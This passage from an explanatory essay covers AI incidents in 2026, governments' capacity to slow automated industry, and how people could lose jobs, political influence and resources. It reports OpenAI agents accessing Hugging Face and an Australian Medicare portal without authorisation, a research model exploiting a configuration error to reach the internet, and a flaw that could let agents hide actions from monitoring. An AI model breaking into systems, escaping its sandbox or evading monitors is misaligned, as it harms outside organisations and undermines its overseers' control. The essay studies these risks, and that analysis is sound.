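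OpenAI has admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The events leading up to the attack had begun in May, so saying it took a week to notice is generous to the company. Hugging Face reacted much faster. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Defenders can sometimes stop an attack without knowing who is behind it.

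The other incident took much longer to come to light. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister later released to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, using an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there read the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

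News of the access took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and OpenAI knew for about two-fifths of that time. AI that searched records faster could have shortened the time before OpenAI knew, but the remaining delay came from people deciding whom to tell, reading an inbox and passing the message on. The government's own systems missed the access altogether. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

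The low stakes may explain some of the delay. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". An agency that learned of an attack on a power station would probably have called the prime minister's office the same day. But officials can't know how serious an incident is until someone tells them. The government has since set up a taskforce and hopes to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

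A new steelworks is much easier to notice than a few unusual requests to a website, so people would probably notice an industrial build-out sooner than they noticed these incidents. They might be slower to notice what the software running it was doing. OpenAI owned the computers in both cases but didn't know at the time what its agents had done. It has now told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

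### Stopping can be quick

Some responses in 2026 were fast. In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get some access to the internet, and the company responded by halting the training of its strongest models. It blocked the models' internet access, had teams of agents try to break out, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI had also paused part of its training for two weeks in August, while Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

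A company can pause its own work without waiting for a new law, and without building or testing anything first. Deciding when it is safe to start again is harder. In October, METR and the research group Redwood Research reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't checked the fixes.

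Texas has paused data-centre approvals, which shows that public authorities can also delay physical construction. Such a pause stops projects that still need permission but leaves existing data centres running. It would therefore slow an automated industry most if imposed early, before most of the machines the industry needed had been built.

### People in slow motion

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks people underestimate how slow they would seem to a machine. In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, he recommends showing them a slow-motion video of a train arriving at a station, where the people on the platform hardly move. He notes that transistors can switch about 10 million times faster than brain cells can fire. If AI systems worldwide thought and acted 10 million times faster than people, they would experience 10 million years for each of ours. A person who took one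 second to answer a question would keep an AI waiting for the equivalent of almost four months. Critch says people would be like plants or rocks to such systems, and he fears that a digital civilisation would show them as little regard as people show wildlife.

He reports that the comparison works well in conversation. He tried it on about 30 people, and the half who also saw the video spent more time thinking of ways things could go wrong. These reactions don't show whether the comparison is accurate.

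The figure of 10 million is probably far too high for thinking. A computer needs a huge number of switching operations to produce one thought, and readers of the post noted that even running an image-recognition model 60 times a second is hard. One reader considered a 100-fold advantage plausible and thought Critch's argument would still mostly hold at that speed. People would then have less than four days to think for every year's worth of thinking the AI did. Even a smaller advantage may make people look helpless, since another reader calculated that the video slows people only about 26-fold.

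The stronger objection is that an AI that thinks 100 times faster can't move a drone or a crane 100 times faster. That would take about 10,000 times as much energy, because the energy of a moving object rises with the square of its speed, and existing machines would break. Some of the AI's plans would also depend on people, who would answer at their usual pace. Critch's supporters reply that an AI could talk to thousands of people at once, and that systems able to avoid waiting for people would have an advantage over those that couldn't. Both replies have some force, since an AI could do more in a given week this way, but physical processes such as the hardening of concrete would still take as long.

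### Rules and defences prepared in advance

People don't have to react as fast as machines act if they have already decided what the machines may do. Suppose a government requires a license for each doubling of automated industry, and each review takes a year. If firms obey the rule, the industry can't double more than once a year, even if its machines could expand it faster. Without such a rule, the industry would keep growing while the government deliberated.

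Governments could enforce such a rule by withholding permits, power or parts. An automated factory needs land and usually a grid connection, and its computers need advanced chips from a handful of suppliers. The United States already uses access to chips as a control. In November 2026 its Commerce Department issued a rule requiring data-centre operators in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, to obtain licences. The rule is meant to keep China from using American-designed chips in offshore data centres, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*.

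A government can control an automated industry by withholding supplies, but only while the industry depends on outside suppliers. Data-centre owners already generate their own power to get around slow grids. If an industry could also make its own chips and machine tools, a government would have little left to withhold and might have to send someone to switch it off. An AI could weaken these controls even earlier by persuading officials and suppliers, since it could talk to thousands of them and would need only a few to agree.

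Automated defences can help where people would be too slow, as they did at Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face's security team and its AI agents with detecting and stopping the intrusion. The team also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Safety filters on leading commercial models blocked its first attempts, so the team switched to a model it could run on its own computers. Other defenders would benefit from arranging access to suitable tools before they need them. Defences against physical machines are harder to prepare because somebody has to build and place them beforehand.

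Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that AI does good or harm when someone deploys it, not when someone develops it, so individuals and institutions have many chances to shape its effects. They recommend resilience, by which they mean the ability to adapt quickly to unforeseen effects. Their argument fits automated industry fairly well, since a design for a robot factory does nothing until somebody builds the factory. It fits the two incidents less well, because both involved systems that OpenAI was using internally and affected outside organisations that had never chosen to deploy those systems.

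### Whether rivals would hold back

Governments may have the means to slow automated industry and still choose not to use them. Binder thinks regulation will undoubtedly slow the build-out but finds it very hard to see how anyone could stop it. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build next door. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology. Countries would always be tempted to allow the robots, because doing so could make them much richer within a few years.

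Events in September 2026 support part of his argument. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for the industry to slow down. Two days later President Donald Trump refused, saying that whoever wins with AI wins. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes the refusal mainly to competition with China, and adds that Trump's allies considered the executives' concerns exaggerated or self-serving. Congress was divided and inactive. Garekar thinks major safety laws or global cooperation are unlikely until serious incidents occur. In that case, several doublings would pass before governments began to decide.

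Trump repeated his refusal at a summit in Shenzhen in November. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) quotes him as opposing any "globalist regulation" of AI. Business Standard quotes the phrase as "robust regulation", which would mean he opposes strong domestic laws as well as international ones. Yet his government had tightened its control over chips only days before. Rivalry therefore makes states more willing to withhold parts from a competitor and less willing to restrain their own companies.

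In September, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to the more modest step of setting up a channel for urgent AI incidents, according to 24hod.sk's *Trump odmieta medzinárodné regulácie AI. Bojí sa, že ohrozia jeho superinteligenciu* (2026). Xi has also called for early-warning systems and said that AI must always remain under human control. The channel could help each side notice trouble sooner, but it wouldn't commit either to act.

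Binder's argument is strongest against a permanent worldwide ban and weaker against a delay or a limit on the rate of growth, either of which could help even if some countries refused to join. Rivals would also have some way of checking whether others were keeping an agreement, because factories and power stations are easier to count from outside than computer programs.

The faster its rival is growing, the further a government falls behind by pausing. Suppose two rivals are the same size and one stops growing for a month. If the other doubles every year, it will end the month about 6 percent larger, which a cautious government might accept. It would be about 20 times as large if it doubled every week. Governments would therefore lose the least ground by pausing early, while growth was still slow and they had the least evidence that a pause was necessary.

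## Whether fast industrial growth would displace people

Even if governments never slowed automated industry, its speed alone would not take away anyone's job, vote or home. China's output doubled about every seven or eight years between 1980 and 2010, and most Chinese people became much richer, although state-owned firms laid off tens of millions of workers. Britain's economy grew by only about 2 percent a year in the early nineteenth century, yet power looms destroyed the handloom weavers' trade. The number of handloom weavers in the cotton industry fell from about 240,000 in the 1820s to fewer than 10,000 by the early 1860s.

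Each kind of displacement needs something besides fast growth.

| Loss | What else it needs | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and wages | Machines that cost less than people at the tasks buyers still want | Enough demand for work that only people can do, or that customers prefer people to do |
| Political influence | Rulers who can manage without people's taxes, work or military service | Elections and courts that the owners of the machines still obey |
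| Land, resources and survival | Industry that takes what people live on, under the direction of someone or something willing to let it | Property rights, environmental law, and AI systems that respect both |

### Jobs and the price of a machine

People could keep their jobs even if machines were better at everything, as long as there were too few machines to do all the work. Similarly, a surgeon who types faster than her assistant still pays the assistant to type, because her hours are limited and worth more in the operating theatre. But if she could buy a copy of herself for less than the assistant's wage, she would have no reason to keep paying the assistant that wage. Binder estimates that robots and computing could replace a worker for about 8 percent of what the worker earns. Someone earning $30 an hour would then have to accept about $2.40 an hour to compete.

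Wages might rise before they fall. Binder thinks the early build-up could draw more people into factories, because higher prices for physical goods would make it worth running idle plants before there were enough robots to staff them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple model in which wages grow at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. While machines do only part of the work, they make the people doing the rest more valuable. When almost everything is automated, too many people compete for the few tasks that remain. A boom in factory jobs would therefore be weak evidence of what workers would earn ten years later.

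### People and horses

Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed input-output tables, expected machines to replace human workers as they had replaced horses. The comparison fits the idea that demand for workers could boom before it collapses. Americans used more and more horses for decades after the first railways opened, partly to haul goods to and from the stations. The number of horses and mules in the country peaked at about 26 million around 1915, then fell to about 3 million by 1960.

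Horses could pull a plough as well in 1960 as in 1915. Tractors and trucks replaced them by doing the work for less than it cost to keep a horse. People have a similar minimum cost, since nobody can live for long on a wage that doesn't cover food and housing.

Horses had little to offer except muscle when machines replaced them, but a farm worker who lost his job to a tractor could learn to build tractors or keep accounts. Such retraining would no longer help if AI and robots could learn each new job as well as people can. Some customers would still want a person, however. Binder mentions babysitting and singing, and expects human services to become expensive compared with manufactured goods. If the owners of automated industry spent heavily on live music and human teachers, the people they hired could earn good wages. It is much less clear whether such jobs could employ billions of people.

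Leontief's comparison of workers to horses is a reasonable guide to wages after full automation, but a poor guide to incomes. Horses owned nothing and couldn't vote, and their owners decided how many to breed. A person whose work has no market value can still live on rent, dividends, a pension or a payment from the state.

### What has happened to young workers

AI has so far affected office work much more than factory work, and researchers disagree about whether it has made starting a career harder for young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three-fifths. Young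 people's employment in the exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a gap of 15 percent a year earlier. The gap came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such trouble in a government survey of households. They looked at June, July and August, when new graduates enter the job market. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added almost two percentage points to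 the rate but did not change the result.

Both findings could be right. A graduate who can't get a job as a programmer may become a sales manager, which lowers employment in an exposed occupation without raising unemployment. Fairlie and Wu's survey also covers far fewer people than the payroll data, so it could miss a modest change.

European evidence is divided too. According to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026), Germany's ifo Institute found that the number of 20- to 24-year-olds working full-time in highly exposed occupations had fallen from about 279,000 to 239,000 since late 2022. A fall in the number of young people or longer training might explain some of that decline. Eurofound, an EU agency, studied all 27 member states and found no disproportionate harm to the young. Hiring had slowed since 2022, but by a similar proportion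 for older workers.

It is also uncertain whether AI caused the American gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that the gap shrinks when they allow for education, that some of the difference between occupations began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap. Fairlie and Wu find some sign that unemployment in 2026 was linked to whether an occupation allows remote work, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after accounting for remote work. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms in which the heaviest spenders on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12 percent in two years. But firms that are already growing can afford more AI, so the spending may not have caused the hiring.

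In the payroll data, employment rose over the period by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. AI may already be making some careers harder to enter in an economy growing at its usual pace, but it has not caused widespread job losses. None of these studies can show what would happen if robots could also do factory and construction work.

### States that need neither taxpayers nor soldiers

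People who lose their jobs could still keep the vote, but Binder worries that votes count partly because governments need the voters. Rulers have always depended on citizens to pay taxes and fight wars, and he thinks this has helped keep governments accountable. If automated factories supplied the revenue and machines did the fighting, rulers could ignore everyone else. He compares such governments with those funded by oil, which can ignore their people "and often do".

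Kulveit and colleagues add that governments once extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. They point out that police and soldiers can refuse orders, which limits what even a dictator can do. An automated security force might obey every order and detect a protest before it began.

Several oil producers are exceptions to the general pattern. Norway was a stable democracy when companies found large oil fields off its coast in 1969. It has remained one, and it saves much of the oil money in a fund for future generations. Mexican voters ended seven decades of one-party rule in 2000, when oil paid for roughly a third of the federal budget. Alaska has used oil money to pay every eligible resident a yearly dividend since 1982. Norway's example suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall if they are in place before it arrives.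 In several Gulf monarchies, by contrast, rulers give citizens generous benefits but little say in government.

The comparison with oil states may understate the danger, because every oil state still needs people. Norway taxes wages and conscripts soldiers. In Iran, the Shah had one of the world's largest oil incomes and a well-equipped army, but in late 1978 striking oil workers almost stopped the country's exports, and in February 1979 the army's commanders declared it neutral. His government fell the same day. Strikers and reluctant soldiers would not have that power over a state with automated oil fields and an automated army.

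Even under full automation, citizens could keep some protection if developers designed military AI to refuse orders to fire on protesters or cancel an election. This would work only if citizens could check the design and a ruler could not change it in secret.

### Land, energy and a habitable climate

An expanding industry could also harm people by taking resources they need to live. Solar panels supplying 1,000 terawatts would cover more land than crops do now, and crops cover about a tenth of the world's land. The first panels would probably go in deserts, where few people live, but later ones might compete with farms. By Binder's figures, a sunny hectare could produce about 3.5 million kilowatt-hours a year. Even at one cent per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would be worth $35,000 before the cost of the equipment. An average hectare of wheat brings in less than $1,000, so factory owners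 could outbid farmers for land without wishing anyone harm.

People could therefore afford more manufactured goods but less of everything that industry can't multiply. Suppose output doubles every year for five years, while most people's incomes double only once. They can buy more robots and furniture than before, but if land prices rise as fast as output, they can afford only a sixteenth as much land. Kulveit and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can no longer afford necessities, even though the economy looks very rich.

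What happens then depends on who directs the industry. Human owners need food and a tolerable climate, so they would have a strong reason to stop well before waste heat warmed the planet by several degrees. That would not necessarily protect other people's homes. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted thousands of tenant families because sheep brought in more money than the tenants did. Although the landlords needed Scotland to stay habitable, they could do without those tenants, and the law allowed the evictions.

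AI systems pursuing their own goals would not need a habitable planet. Robots don't eat, and they could work in heat or polluted air that would kill a person. But such systems would threaten human survival only if developers failed to give them acceptable goals and the systems controlled enough mines, factories and weapons that nobody could switch them off. Yudkowsky and Soares expect both to happen if anyone builds a superintelligence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face partly met the first condition, because they acted without authorisation, but they did not meet the second, because OpenAI could turn off the computers they ran on.

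### Losing control slowly

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their jobs, influence and eventually their means of survival without any sudden change. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to pay for labour, so the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. People influence it deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Firms and governments also serve people because they can't operate without them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

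As AI took over more of the work, people would have less influence as consumers, because they would have less money to spend, and as workers, because a strike would no longer stop production. This could happen without any AI deceiving people or seeking power. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country may feel the same pressure from its rivals. Firms and students would also stop investing in skills they expected machines to replace, which would make the machines harder to do without.

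Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but have less and less effect on what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet their basic needs. Either could take decades, and faster growth would mainly leave people less time to respond.

The obvious remedy, taxing automated industry to pay everyone an income, would make citizens dependent on the state, according to Kulveit and colleagues. The state would no longer depend on them for revenue, and its other reasons for listening to them would be weakening at the same time. They conclude that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

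Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the forecast by Kulveit and colleagues includes only feedback that makes the problem worse and leaves out most of what societies do when they feel threatened. He expects people to organise and fight over AI, perhaps well before it can replace them, because people act on what they believe is coming. An expectation of mass unemployment could produce new laws, strikes or violence while most people still have jobs, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail.

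Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't show that people would win. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that rich companies would lobby against it and that automated policing would make protest less effective. Neither paper estimates how strong the resistance would be. Jedlička's point about timing is important, though, because workers can win more from a strike while employers still need them.

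Another reply is that if everyone had a capable AI system that faithfully served them, it could read new laws, warn them about bad bargains and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues answer that even if each system did exactly what its user wanted, competition could still push society in a direction nobody had chosen. For example, every firm's AI might correctly advise the firm to replace its staff.

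Owning assets is a better defence for people who have them. Suppose a family owns a small share of an economy that reinvests nearly everything and doubles every year. If the family spends 1 percent of its wealth each year, after five years it still has about 95 percent of its original share, now worth around 30 times as much. Hanson's forecast that owners would live comfortably depends on growth of this kind. Rising asset values don't help people who own no assets, and the poorer half of the world's adults hold only about 2 percent of global wealth.

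### How everyone could become rich

The strongest argument for expecting a good outcome starts with how much automated industry could produce. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than 10 times today's physical output. He thinks this would be possible within a decade or so of full automation, since the machines that make drones could also build houses and hospitals. He thinks the biggest obstacles would be political.

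A rough calculation shows how much sharing this would require. World output is now about $14,000 a year per person. Ten times that output would give everyone $140,000 a year only if it were shared equally and almost none of it went into further growth. At 40 times today's output, a quarter of the total would provide the same income. If industry grew 16- to 64-fold before it reached the Earth's limits on land and heat, giving everyone today's average income would take only about 2 to 6 percent of output. Giving everyone a wealthy American's living standard would take at least 16 to 63 percent, unless industry came to produce more with each unit of energy.

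Societies already support many people who don't work. Retired people live on pensions and savings, and courts uphold their claims even though employers no longer need them. Governments could extend similar support to everyone by giving each citizen shares in automated industry while voters still had the power to demand them. Shares would be harder to take away than a yearly payment, so citizens would be somewhat less dependent on the state. But retired people vote, and the workers who support them expect to retire one day. Both groups therefore have reasons to keep the system going, and the owners of automated factories might not share those reasons.

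People who expect a good outcome assume that property, tax and election laws will still bind whoever controls the machines once that group can manage without everyone else. Binder, in warning about oil states, and Kulveit and colleagues assume instead that such laws have held largely because rulers and owners needed other people. People who expect extinction assume that developers won't be able to control the goals of very capable AI, in which case it will matter little how fairly people have divided the shares.
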